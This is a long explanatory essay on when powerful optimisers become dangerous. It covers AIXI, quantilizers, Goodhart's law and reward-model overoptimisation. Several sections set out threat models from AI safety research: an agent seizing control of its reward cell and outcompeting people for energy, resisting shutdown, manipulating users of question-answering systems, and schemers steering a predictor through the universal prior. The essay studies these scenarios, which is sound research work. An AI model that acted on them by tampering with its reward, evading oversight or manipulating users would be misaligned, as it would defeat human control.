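# At what capability level unlimited computation or a powerful optimiser becomes dangerous

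## What is being asked, and why does it matter?

An optimiser is a system that searches among possible outputs for those that score high on some measure. Route planners, chess programs and the procedures that train neural networks are all optimisers. People have run such programs for decades without much harm. Since at least 2008, though, some researchers have argued that a strong enough optimiser with a wide enough choice of actions could cause a catastrophe that the people running it could not prevent. They argue that this could happen without malice or malfunction if the optimiser were very good at searching for the wrong thing.

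If they are right, there is a danger level somewhere between the route planner and that machine. It would have to be high for people to safely use strong systems on problems they can't solve themselves, such as designing machines built to atomic precision, or on a "pivotal act", which would stop others from building dangerous AI for a long time. Governments that want to set a legal limit also need to know what quantity to limit.

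### Two machines

An ordinary chess program with a thousand times more computing time per move plays better, but it doesn't search a thousand times further ahead. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so a program that tried every continuation would search only about one more move by each side (35 × 35 = 1,225). Real programs skip bad lines and get further. However much computing time the program has, its output is still a legal chess move.

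A planner might search over real-world actions, such as sending messages, moving money and running code on other computers, and score each plan by its predicted result. With little computing time, it finds plans that its operators would have thought of themselves. With a thousand times more, it compares plans that would never have occurred to them, and some of those may score well because they mislead the operators or keep them from switching the planner off. These harmful plans were also among the weaker search's candidates, but it was unlikely to find them. The scoring treats them like any other plan unless someone has designed it to distinguish them.

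Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from a European research project, uses this contrast to object to a claim by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. Omohundro (2008) wrote that even a chess-playing robot would, without special precautions, resist being turned off, break into other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. The post argues that a chess algorithm's goal has meaning only inside the space of moves its designers defined, so extra computation cannot take the program outside that space. It grants that a program whose search space included actions beyond the game could be expected to find the tactics Omohundro describes.

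The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In a March 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009, *AGI-08 Talk*) defined an intelligent system as one that pursues a goal by acting in the world, so his robot was a real-world planner from the start. The objection is weaker where it assumes that people always define the search space. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) points out that training can produce a neural network that itself searches over plans. Nobody specifies the space such a network searches, and its developers may not know how wide it is.

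### The terms

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* also defines an optimiser more strictly, as a system that searches internally and contains an explicit representation of its objective. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it isn't an optimiser by this definition because its designer did the searching.

Search strength expresses how small a target the optimiser hits. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the usual measure. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, counts the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the optimiser reached (call this n), compares them with all possible outcomes (N), and puts the result in bits:

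search strength = log₂(N / n)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives an example in which the second-best of eight outcomes is worth 2 bits of optimisation, because two of the eight are at least that good. If only one outcome in a million is at least as good, the figure is about 20 bits, and each further bit halves that fraction. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody can calculate the exact figure for the vast majority of real problems, but he offered it as a standard to reason with.

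A proxy is the measurable score that an optimiser pursues in place of what its users want. In Omohundro's example, a chess robot has a register that records how many games it has won. If its designers define its goal as making the number in that register as large as possible, a subprogram that increases the number directly serves the goal better than playing chess does.

Unlimited computation refers to an imagined computer that finishes any finite calculation at once. Such a computer could play perfect chess by following every possible game to its end. No one can build it, but it lets people ask what a program would do regardless of how much computation it needs.

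Real machines use computation in two stages. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) developers use to train a model. Inference compute is the number of operations the trained model uses each time it works on a problem. A model that works on a question for an hour instead of a minute uses sixty times the inference compute, but its training compute doesn't change.

### Three ways to state a danger level

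One can state a danger level as an amount of computation, a strength of search, or the hardest task the system can do. Lawmakers have favoured computation because developers can estimate it before training. For a system that searches by trying outputs blindly, search strength rises with computation. Hitting a target of b bits takes about 2ᵇ tries, so a thousand times more computation adds roughly ten bits. Better methods can hit the same target with less computation, so the amount of computation alone doesn't determine search strength, and neither figure measures the harm the system could do.

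Suppose a program plans a delivery van's route through 20 stops. The stops can go in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and the shortest one (or its equally short reverse) is a target of about 60 bits. Blind search would need roughly 10¹⁸ tries, but a textbook method finds the answer in about 400 million steps, which a laptop can do in seconds.

Suppose a different program has a large language model draft 1,000 e-mails and then picks the one most likely to make an employee give up a password. Picking the best of 1,000 amounts to only 10 bits of search strength, far less than the van planner's. Yet the e-mail program uses many millions of times more arithmetic, and it would worry a security officer, while the van planner is harmless. The number of bits also depends on what one counts as a candidate. If one counts every possible string of letters, and not just the 1,000 drafts, the same e-mail amounts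 to more than a thousand bits.

More search also doesn't always produce much better results. A commenter under *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) imagined an easy problem in which every solution has a value between 0 and 1, and half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99. One bit of search gets the optimiser to 0.99, and a hundred more bits can add at most 0.01. A danger level in bits therefore means little until someone specifies the problem, especially how much worse for people the highest-scoring outputs are than the merely good ones.

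Defining the danger level as a task that a system can perform stays closest to what people fear, but tasks don't fall into a single order. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, starts from the observation that AI had solved several "grand challenges", including chess, with systems far less general than people had expected to need. A system may therefore perform an impressive task and be able to do nothing else, so a list of alarming tasks could lead people to treat a narrow, harmless program as dangerous.

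### Means and goals

Instrumental convergence is the claim that the same means serve most goals. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, argued that a machine that is turned off plays no chess, so a machine whose goal is good chess should try to stay on. The same reasoning applies to resources. The machine needs computing power to run its algorithms, and Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that it would benefit from money for chess books and tutors. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), made the more careful claim that certain means raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. His argument for self-preservation assumes a goal that extends some way into the future, which a system that answers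 one question from fixed data may not have. He also expected more intelligent agents to recognise these means more reliably. If that is correct, the effect grows with capability, and its absence in weak systems is poor evidence that strong ones will lack it.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. A highly intelligent system could have no aim except to count the grains of sand on Boracay. By intelligence Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so the thesis could hold even if there were moral facts that every fully rational being would act on. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as physically possible machines and as theoretical ones such as AIXI, a mathematical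 design too demanding for any real computer to run. These claims are about what is possible and leave open which goals a given training method will produce. They do remove one reason for doubting that a dangerous capability level exists, which is the hope that a machine would become benevolent simply by becoming more intelligent.

### Where the question came from

Some early writers worried about the sheer size of computations. Alex Altair collected their concerns in *Computation Hazards* (2012), published on the forum LessWrong, which defined a computation hazard as a large negative consequence that may arise merely from vast amounts of computation. One of his examples, from a 2008 post by Yudkowsky, is a program that predicts people by simulating them so accurately that the simulated people suffer. In another, engineers test a supercomputer on chess or Go by having it try every possible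 strategy. If the game's rules are rich enough to express any computation, the test would eventually run every algorithm, including dangerous ones. Altair also considered a large computation that happens to start running a self-improving agent, and wrote that it is difficult to say how far the agent may safely run.

A commenter answered that a board of standard size can hold only trivial machines, and that brute force would never reach the interesting algorithms even with a galaxy's worth of hardware. Altair agreed that computations which run most algorithms were unrealistic and mostly of philosophical interest, and he doubted whether his concept picked out a natural category. His concession matters for any attempt to state a danger level in units of computation, because the remaining worry was about computations that select for powerful agents, and those agents result from the selection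 rather than from the amount of computation alone.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, doubted that strong selection had to be dangerous either. His 2012 critique of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, included the "tool AI" objection, which *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012) reprints. His example was Google Maps, which scores many routes and displays the best one, which the user can ignore. More generally, both a tool and an agent first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out the action, whereas the tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely consequences and the alternatives. Programmers can build the tool wherever they can separate these two steps, and Karnofsky thought that a general AI in tool mode could be extraordinarily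 useful and far safer. *Tools versus agents* illustrates the difference with a request to prevent human suffering. The search might find two plans, one to kill everyone and one to cure all diseases. With a tool, a person reads the plans before anything happens.

Yudkowsky had already answered a similar idea in an essay that Karnofsky's objection quotes. He argued that a system that only answers questions still has to decide how to think and how to pick good answers out of all possible ones, so it must be a powerful optimiser anyway. Karnofsky found this vague and said it did not explain why ordinary software runs in tool mode without trouble. He has a point about ordinary software, but the calculation in the first step is the same for tool and agent, so his safeguard depends on a person noticing what is wrong with a plan. A person could easily spot a plan to kill everyone, but flaws become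 harder to notice as the search gets stronger and the plans get stranger. The score can also cause trouble. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* notes that a question-answering system might manipulate its users into asking easy and useless questions.

In September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed this question in a long text conversation. Ngo expected that people could fairly safely put questions to a human-level intelligence that had not evolved to do anything like taking over the world, and even to one noticeably above human level. He therefore asked how far above human level a system trained only to answer questions and understand the world could get before it would decide to take over. Yudkowsky replied that the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein, which he would usually see as very narrow, made a structural difference in this rare case. He thought an AI at the lower level that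 had trained only on subjects like mathematics would probably not destroy the world, if Ngo was right about what was going on inside it. He was more concerned about an AI at Einstein's level. He gave his answer in terms of human ability, without a figure in operations or bits.

Later in the same 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky spoke of "cranking up" an AI, and Ngo asked whether he meant using more compute on the same data. Yudkowsky said he meant running it "with larger bounds on the for loops, over more GPUs", which means running the same program with a longer search on more processors. He said this was possible with MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind that can be run at a greater search depth, but not with OpenAI's language model GPT-3. He thought the AI that kills people was likely to be one that could be cranked up in this way. Cranking up in this sense mostly means using more inference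 compute. Language models can now be cranked up too, because developers let them spend far more computation on a hard question than on an easy one.

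## What would go wrong if computation were unlimited?

The extreme case is a program with no limit on its search. Theorists call the study of such programs unbounded analysis, and their usual example is chess. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) describes a machine that follows every possible game to its end, then works backwards from the wins, draws and losses to the best first move. The rules force every game to end, so the search is finite. With games of about 40 moves, there are some 10¹²⁰ variations. At one variation per microsecond, the machine would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its opening move.

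The program was useless for playing chess in practice, but it showed that a machine could play in principle. Edgar Allan Poe had argued in 1836 that no arrangement of gears could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the one before. Shannon's search gave a procedure that a machine could follow to choose each move. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, after another 47 years and several new ideas.

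Researchers at MIRI apply the same test to AI safety. If people can't write a program that would do what they want on an unlimited computer, then they lack something besides hardware. MIRI claims that even with such a computer, nobody knows how to write a general AI that would be safe to run, though nobody has proved that no such program exists.

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter argues that unlimited computation makes perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because nobody has stated those problems exactly. He offered AIXI as an exact statement of the general problem.

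### How AIXI chooses

AIXI works in cycles. In each cycle the agent performs an action and receives an observation together with a number, the reward. Its goal is the largest possible sum of rewards up to some final cycle, the horizon. If it knew how its environment worked, it could try out every course of action in advance and take the best. It doesn't know, so it does the following:

1. It takes every program q that could be the environment, meaning every program that turns actions into observations and rewards. It drops those that would not have produced what it has seen so far.
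2. It gives each remaining program a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight.
3. For each policy p (a complete rule for what to do after any history), it calculates V(p, q), the total reward the policy would earn up to the horizon if q were the true environment.
4. It finds the policy with the highest weighted total and performs that policy's next action.

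next action = the next action of the policy p that maximises Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(p, q), summed over all remaining q

Suppose only two programs remain, one of 10 bits and one of 13 bits, so the shorter one has eight times the weight. Action A earns 1 if the shorter program is right, action B earns 10 if the longer one is right, and each earns nothing otherwise. Multiplying each reward by its program's relative weight gives A a score of 8 and B a score of 10. AIXI therefore chooses B, even though it gives the longer program only a one in nine chance of being right, because the reward is large enough to outweigh the low probability.

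A program's length depends on the language it is written in. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes the choice of that language as an open question with no answer in sight. Switching languages changes the lengths by no more than a constant, but a constant of 20 bits can change a program's weight by a factor of about a million. For a pure predictor, enough data eventually makes up for a poor choice of language, but an agent may have to act before it has enough data. In an example of Hutter's, the agent's first action sends it either to "heaven", where every later reward is 1, or to "hell", where every later reward is 0. The agent has no information about which action leads where, and no amount of computation can supply it.

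### AIXI-tl and its price

Even a computer that finishes any finite calculation instantly could not run AIXI exactly. A program can approximate AIXI's choice ever more closely, but it can never confirm that it has found that choice. Hutter therefore designed AIXI-tl, which needs a vast but finite amount of computation. It considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per cycle.

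AIXI-tl first searches all possible proofs up to a chosen length for ones showing that a program never overstates the reward it can expect, and it keeps the programs that pass. In every cycle it runs all of these programs, each of which proposes an action and a figure for the expected reward, and it performs the action with the highest figure. Hutter showed that, measured by these figures, AIXI-tl does at least as well as any program within the limits for which a short enough proof exists. It can miss a program that acts well but lacks such a proof.

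Each cycle takes about t × 2ˡ steps. Arbital's *Unphysically large finite computer* guesses that clever people might get a googol (10¹⁰⁰) computations out of this universe. If t is a billion steps, roughly a second's work for one processor, a googol steps is enough for one cycle with l at about 302 bits, a program of some 38 characters. For programs of one megabyte, which is small by present standards, 2ˡ has about 2.4 million digits. The search for proofs adds to this, and Hutter expected it to take far more computation than the cycles themselves, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

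### The argument that AIXI would seize its reward

A reward has to reach the agent physically, such as when someone presses a button or a computer writes a number to memory. In 2022 Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *AI Magazine* that a sufficiently advanced agent would take control of whatever delivers the reward.

The agent could explain its past rewards either by how well it did the task or by the number in the memory cell. Both explanations predict the same observations while the system works as intended, so the agent needs an experiment to tell them apart, such as changing the number while the task is going badly. The experiment shows that the number determines the reward, and the agent learns that it can have the maximum reward for as long as it controls the cell. People might take the cell back, so the agent has a reason to keep making that less likely, and it can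 always use more energy to do so. In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the agent eventually outcompetes people for energy and leaves none for growing food.

Oxford's summary mentions two assumptions. Cohen's *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay he wrote for a prize competition, lists six:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about its environment.
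2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts on them rationally.
3. It has no large built-in bias against the cell explanation.
4. An experiment to separate the two explanations is cheap, whichever of them is true.
5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules a feat out, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at a game if winning is possible.

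AIXI satisfies the first two assumptions by construction. Cohen says that the sixth amounts to saying that "dangerous AI" is a coherent concept, since he defines a dangerously advanced AI as one that could take over the world if it wanted to. He makes no claim about "merely Einstein-level agents" and doesn't expect human-level AI to be an existential danger except by helping to build something stronger. So the argument describes what an agent above the danger level would do, but doesn't specify where that level is.

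The third and fourth assumptions look weakest. Cohen expects the third to fail for an agent that has only seen chess boards. "The world is a chess board and winning brings reward" is a much shorter description than one that includes the Earth, a computer on it and a memory cell in that computer. AIXI weights programs by length, so the number of extra bits in the longer description determines how strongly AIXI favours the shorter one.

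Suppose, for illustration, that the cell explanation needs 20 more bits than the other, which gives it about a millionth of the other's weight. Honest work earns 0.9 per cycle, and control of the cell would earn 1. With a billion cycles left, control would bring an extra 100 million, so the experiment has an expected gain of about 100. The agent should run it if doing so sacrifices less reward than that. With only a million cycles left, the expected gain is about 0.1, and the agent should leave the cell alone unless trying sacrifices almost no reward. If the cell explanation needs 1,000 more bits, no physically plausible horizon is long enough. The conclusion therefore depends on a long horizon and on an agent that already has good reason to believe in the computer that houses its reward. Cohen accepts the point about horizons and calls short-sightedness a straightforward way to cast serious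 doubt on the fourth assumption.

His answer to the third is that economically useful agents have to deal with the real world, and that developers will probably give them ready-made models of it. People can also get useful results from an agent confined to a small mathematical world, and he names AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, as a possible example. But he argues that a very advanced agent could pick out such problems better than its operators could, so they would have little incentive to confine it. This is a prediction about what developers will find convenient, and it doesn't show that an agent confined in this way would seize anything.

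Developers can also design a system so that the fifth assumption fails. Cohen has proposed sealing the agent in a box with its human operator for the length of an episode and using tripwires to end the episode if anything threatens the seal. He doubts that many developers would do this unless regulators required it.

Cohen also estimated probabilities, which he says he chose to be optimistic. He gave a 25% chance that the third assumption fails for at least 35% of very advanced agents, and a 3% chance that it fails for at least 90%. He gave a 10% chance that every such agent breaks at least one assumption, which is the case that matters if a single agent is enough for a catastrophe. After adding laws, enforcement and other ways of stopping dangerous AI, he reached a survival chance of at most 61%. These are one person's judgements, and the total is sensitive to them, since 48 of the 61 points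 come from his guesses about institutions.

A different objection is that an agent might see that seizing the reward would work and still not want to. A commenter under Cohen's essay compares it to a monk who knows that narcotics would feel more rewarding than meditation but declines them because they would change what he cares about. Cohen replies with a thought experiment in which someone keeps dropping an agent into unfamiliar video games and lets it play each one 50 times. To do well, the agent must find out what produces reward in each game and then do that, and Cohen sees no reason why an agent with this skill would use it only in games. This shows that a very capable agent needs to be able to pursue reward, but it is weaker evidence that the agent would pursue reward above everything else. AIXI maximises reward by definition, so the proof about it can't settle whether a trained neural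 network would do the same.

Other researchers have tried to change the design. In *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) asked whether sufficiently capable agents will always find ways to shortcut their reward. In the 2019 version, they describe a 1954 experiment in which researchers put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains, and they see no reason in principle why an advanced reward maximiser could not use similar shortcuts. In one of their designs, the agent judges every plan by its current reward function, so it gains nothing by rewriting that function. Cohen objects that the agent would still gain by feeding the function false observations, and that their remedy for this needs an agent that already has a perfect model of the world, which nobody can write.

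### An agent outside its own world

Hutter's definition separates the agent from its environment. Each has a private working memory, and they exchange only actions, observations and rewards. Real computers are part of the world they act on, and people can unplug them.

AIXI treats itself as separate from its environment, which causes two problems. First, it considers only environments that a computer could at least approximate from below, and AIXI itself isn't in that class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) concludes that if the world contains a second AIXI, the true environment isn't among the programs the first one considers. Second, AIXI can't represent its own calculations as events in the world, so it might drop an anvil on its processor without foreseeing that this would end them. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and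 Hutter (2025) attempt to prove that such failures occur, using a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions along with its observations. They also review progress towards a successful theory of agents inside their worlds, so the problem was still open in 2025, even with unlimited computation.

AIXI's design treats the agent as separate from its environment, which weakens the case that it would resist being switched off more than the case that it would seize control of its reward. The usual argument for resistance requires an agent to understand that it can be switched off, and AIXI understands that poorly. But the button or memory cell that delivers its reward is part of the environment, which AIXI models very well. An AIXI that is careless with its own processor could still fight people for the button. AIXI-tl doesn't remove the problem, because it keeps the same separation.

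### A predictor with no goal

A natural response is to drop the reward and the actions and keep only the prediction, in the hope that a system without goals has no reason to seize anything. The ideal predictor is Solomonoff induction, which AIXI uses in an extended form. Solomonoff induction runs every program, keeps those whose output matches the data so far, and predicts the next item by a vote in which shorter programs get more weight, as they do in AIXI. The weights that programs have before any data arrives are called the universal prior.

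According to Hutter, if the process that generates the data takes K bits to describe, the predictor's expected squared errors sum to at most about 0.35 × K plus a constant over all time. For a process of 1,000 bits, that is roughly 350. This is a very good bound for an endless stream of data, but it doesn't restrict when the errors occur.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that someone might choose when some of them occur. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument. Some short programs simulate whole universes. Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off by a few simple rules, takes very little code and can produce rich patterns. Evolution might produce reasoning beings in such a universe. If those beings worked out that people elsewhere make decisions using the universal prior, they could try to influence those decisions by controlling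 the output of the program they live in.

Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) calls the universe with the predictor Predictoria and the one with the schemers Adversaria. The two universes have no physical contact. The schemers simulate Predictoria, find the data its predictor receives and write the same data to the place in their own universe that the program reads as its output. They copy accurately until a prediction matters to them, then write something else.

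For this to work, Adversaria must have a short program, life must arise there, and its inhabitants must care about other universes and manage to simulate the right one. The whole program, including the instruction for where to read the output, must also be short enough. Until the betrayal, it fits the data as well as the honest program does, so their relative weight depends only on their lengths. Nobody can calculate either length to within ten bits, but a ten-bit difference is enough to decide which program controls the prediction, because the shorter one gets 1,024 times the weight.

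Critics have replied that anything worth predicting has a simple cause, and that a program which computes the data from that cause doesn't need the extra code for a civilisation. Defenders answer that this program needs extra code too, because it must describe the physics of Predictoria and then pick out one particular stream of data in it. The inhabitants of Adversaria can work out which stream to pick by thinking, which doesn't make their program any longer.

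*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a different objection. No program can compute the universal prior, so beings inside a program can't use it or simulate anyone who does. A commenter under Wyeth's post suggests using a version that allows only programs up to a certain length and running time, which a program could compute and which keeps the main guarantees. This answers the objection but makes the argument's conditions harder to meet, because the history of Adversaria, including its evolution and its simulations of other universes, must fit within the time limit. In 2025 Wyeth came to give the argument some credence, though he kept many reservations. The list of posts on *Malign Prior Arguments* includes a 2022 reply by Charlie Steiner titled "The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal."

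If the argument works, a predictor on an unlimited computer could be dangerous even with no goal of its own, because the programs it runs would contain beings that have goals. The argument is much weaker for real machines. A neural network trained on text doesn't run every short program, and nobody has shown that such a network could contain anything like Adversaria.

### Harm from the calculation itself

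Running every program could also cause harm without any schemers or anyone acting on the prediction, because some of the programs may contain people who suffer. Altair's *Computation Hazards* warns about such simulations. Solomonoff induction is a clear case of what he called computations that run most algorithms. His list of hazards also includes a predictor that gains control over its user and a powerful agent that escapes its confinement.

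Altair considered safeguards, such as limiting the complexity of what a machine may run. Another is a "nonperson predicate", a test that engineers would apply to a program before running it to make sure it isn't a person. He thought writing a full test might be as hard as building a safe general AI.

Altair conceded that running most algorithms is unrealistic, and the arithmetic mostly supports him. A googol steps would be enough to run every program of up to about 166 bits for 10⁵⁰ steps each. Nobody knows whether any program that short would produce a mind in that time, and the solar system could supply only a tiny fraction of those steps. Simulated suffering is a more practical concern for a machine built to model people closely, because it could simulate them without running every other program too.

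### From the limit to real machines

In the comments under his published discussion with Yudkowsky, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah discussed debate, a training method in which AIs argue against each other and a judge decides who wins. Steven Byrnes, another researcher, had argued that the simplest version would more likely than not produce an AI that could get more of what it wanted by taking over the world. Byrnes left for later the question of capability windows, meaning the chance that such an AI would be useful before it was dangerous. Shah replied that these windows were "totally part of the objection", and that anyone who ignores limits on compute can "just run AIXI" and die immediately.

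"Immediately" is an exaggeration, since AIXI starts out knowing nothing and has to learn from observations, but his point holds. If we ignore limits on computation, then Hutter has already written a complete program for a dangerous agent, and there is no point debating whether some training method is safe. AIXI is no evidence against the possibility Shah was defending, that real systems, which do have limits, become useful enough before they become that kind of agent.

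Cohen's argument is evidence that more computation would not by itself make a reward maximiser safe. AIXI makes no calculation errors, yet on Cohen's assumptions it still takes control of the reward button. A developer may be right to expect a stronger system to understand what people meant, but AIXI would use that understanding to get more reward.

Results about AIXI are hard to extend to finite machines, even in theory. Two standard defences of the universal prior are that different versions of it agree given enough data and that computers can approximate it. Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that these defences are in tension, because the approximations don't always converge. A proof about the ideal predictor may therefore fail for a program that approximates it.

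AIXI-tl is also a poor guide to how much computation a dangerous system would need. A thousand times more hardware lets it consider programs only ten bits longer. Hutter similarly pointed out that an earlier time-limited version is guaranteed to beat any brute-force chess player that runs in a reasonable time, but is useless in practice because such players are very poor. Better methods made chess programs strong long before hardware came close to searching Shannon's 10¹²⁰ variations. An ordinary phone can beat any grandmaster, while AIXI-tl would need a googol steps to choose a single action by considering programs of 38 characters.

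## How hard can a proxy be optimised before the result turns bad?

AIXI maximises its reward, but developers with an imperfect proxy can stop early. For example, they can have a model write 1,000 answers and keep the one that scores best. Picking the best of 1,000 answers applies about 10 bits of search strength, and picking the best of a billion applies about 30. If results turned bad at a known number of bits, developers would know how many answers they could safely compare.

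That number would depend on whether one counts outcomes or actions, and Yudkowsky counted outcomes. A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not land heads on its next flip. About half of all outcomes meet that goal, so by Yudkowsky's measure the AI can exert at most about one bit of optimisation, even if it vaporises the coin and builds a vast structure around a star to keep checking that the coin is gone. Counting actions gives a more sensible figure, because almost nobody who wanted to avoid heads would do that. One proposal for limiting optimisers counts actions, relative to what people usually do.

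### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, called her design a quantilizer and wrote it up for a workshop held in 2016. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. The design has four steps:

1. The developers choose a base distribution that they trust, such as the actions a person might take, each weighted by how likely a person is to take it.
2. The system ranks these actions by the proxy.
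3. It keeps the top fraction q, measured by base probability, and discards the rest.
4. It picks one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

With q = 1, a quantilizer imitates its base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes an ordinary maximiser. At q = 1/1,000, it applies about 10 bits of optimisation.

Taylor proved a limit on the harm it can do. Write γ(a) for the base probability of action a, and c(a) for its harm, which is never negative. Discarding the low-ranked actions and rescaling the rest multiplies each survivor's probability by 1/q, and no action gains more than that. Therefore:

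expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ Σ (γ(a) / q) · c(a) = (1/q) × expected harm of the base

The proxy doesn't appear in this derivation, so the bound holds however bad the proxy is. A similar bound holds for keeping the best of n random outputs. An output can be chosen only if it is among the n draws, which has probability at most n · γ(a), so the expected harm is at most n times that of the base.

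Suppose one in a billion of the base distribution's actions would cause a catastrophe. If q is one in a thousand, the chance of catastrophe is at most one in a million. If q is one in a billion, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing, because the top billionth of the distribution could consist entirely of catastrophic actions. The true risk may be much lower in both cases, since it reaches the bound only if every catastrophic action scores high enough to be in the top fraction q.

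The same rescaling also limits the quantilizer's chance of success. If the base succeeds with probability s, the quantilizer succeeds with probability at most s/q, so it can't be reliable unless q is about as small as s. The best guarantee for a reliable quantilizer is therefore that its chance of catastrophe is at most the base's chance of catastrophe divided by the base's chance of success. In this example, that limit is one in 100,000 if a person would happen to find a solution once in 10,000 tries, but if they would find one only once in a trillion tries, the limit is above 1 and guarantees nothing.

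This is a serious limitation for feats that no human has done. Nobody has designed a self-copying machine built to atomic precision, so nobody knows how often human-like actions would produce a working design, though it must be very rarely. Such actions probably would not produce a success more often than a catastrophe.

Splitting the feat into small steps at which people often succeed may not keep a quantilizer safe. According to MIRI's summary, quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, probably because the bound loosens with each choice. With q = 0.1, each choice can make an action ten times more likely than under the base distribution, so 20 choices in a row can make a particular sequence 10²⁰ times more likely. The risks would only add, not multiply, if every catastrophe came from a single bad step, but the bound gives no useful guarantee if catastrophes come from combinations of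 steps that look harmless one at a time.

Taylor also showed that no other method gives a better guarantee. *When to use quantilization*, a post on LessWrong, explains that any method that puts much more weight on one action does worse in the worst case, because all the hidden harm might lie in that action. A commenter under *Explained simply: quantilizers* concluded that developers who can specify a safe policy, but know nothing about the harm except that it is never negative, might as well quantilize.

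If hidden losses have a known limit, developers can maximise the proxy and accept a loss up to that limit. If hidden effects can be hugely good as well as hugely bad, even a quantilizer has no guarantee, since it might discard the rare good actions that made the base distribution acceptable. Only plain imitation is then safe, and *When to use quantilization* treats this case as the appropriate model for fully general, autonomous tasks. Quantilizing by sampling also becomes impractical as optimisation increases, since 10 bits takes about 1,000 samples but 30 bits takes about a billion. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter called how to train a quantilizer an open problem.

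### Goodhart's law

Quantilizers are a response to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, distinguished four ways this happens, and stronger search affects them differently.

In regressional failure, the proxy is true quality plus random error, so the top-scoring output's score is probably higher than its true quality. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, an output that scores 4 points above average has an expected quality only 2 points above average. That is still an improvement, and a higher score still predicts higher quality.

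In extremal failure, which is worse, the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not outside it. Within the amounts farmers normally use, more fertiliser may go with a larger crop, but a field given as much fertiliser as possible grows nothing. A weak search rarely leaves the ordinary range, so a proxy can work well at 10 bits of optimisation and fail at 30.

Causal failure occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. Children in homes with many books tend to read well, but a school that sends books to every home may not improve anyone's reading. Adversarial failure requires another agent with its own aims, such as a website owner who learns how a search engine ranks pages and fills a worthless page with popular search terms.

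*Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* describes regressional and extremal failures as mistakes of over-optimisation, which developers should be able to avoid. That seems right if they know where the ordinary range ends, which several groups have tried to find by experiment.

### Where quality peaks

Developers of language models often train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and use its score as the proxy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when optimisation against such a proxy goes on too long. Using human judges would have required a very large number of judgements, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained proxy models on those labels. They then optimised against the proxies and graded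 the results with the gold model.

Their measure of optimisation was the KL divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For the best of n answers it is conventionally log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. Writing d for its square root, they fitted these formulas to the gain in gold score:

best of n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

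The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors offset that gain. Both differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the proxy model and of its training set. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall.

For the best of n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. As an illustration, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, quality peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to the best of about 1,400 answers (10.5 bits). At d = 5, or the best of about 200 billion answers (37.5 bits), the result is no better than an answer picked at random, and comparing still more answers makes it worse.

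Later work suggests that the problem also occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with GPT-4 as the judge. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted their results too, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well as the formula, so their data support a peak more strongly than they support the formula's logarithm. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse.

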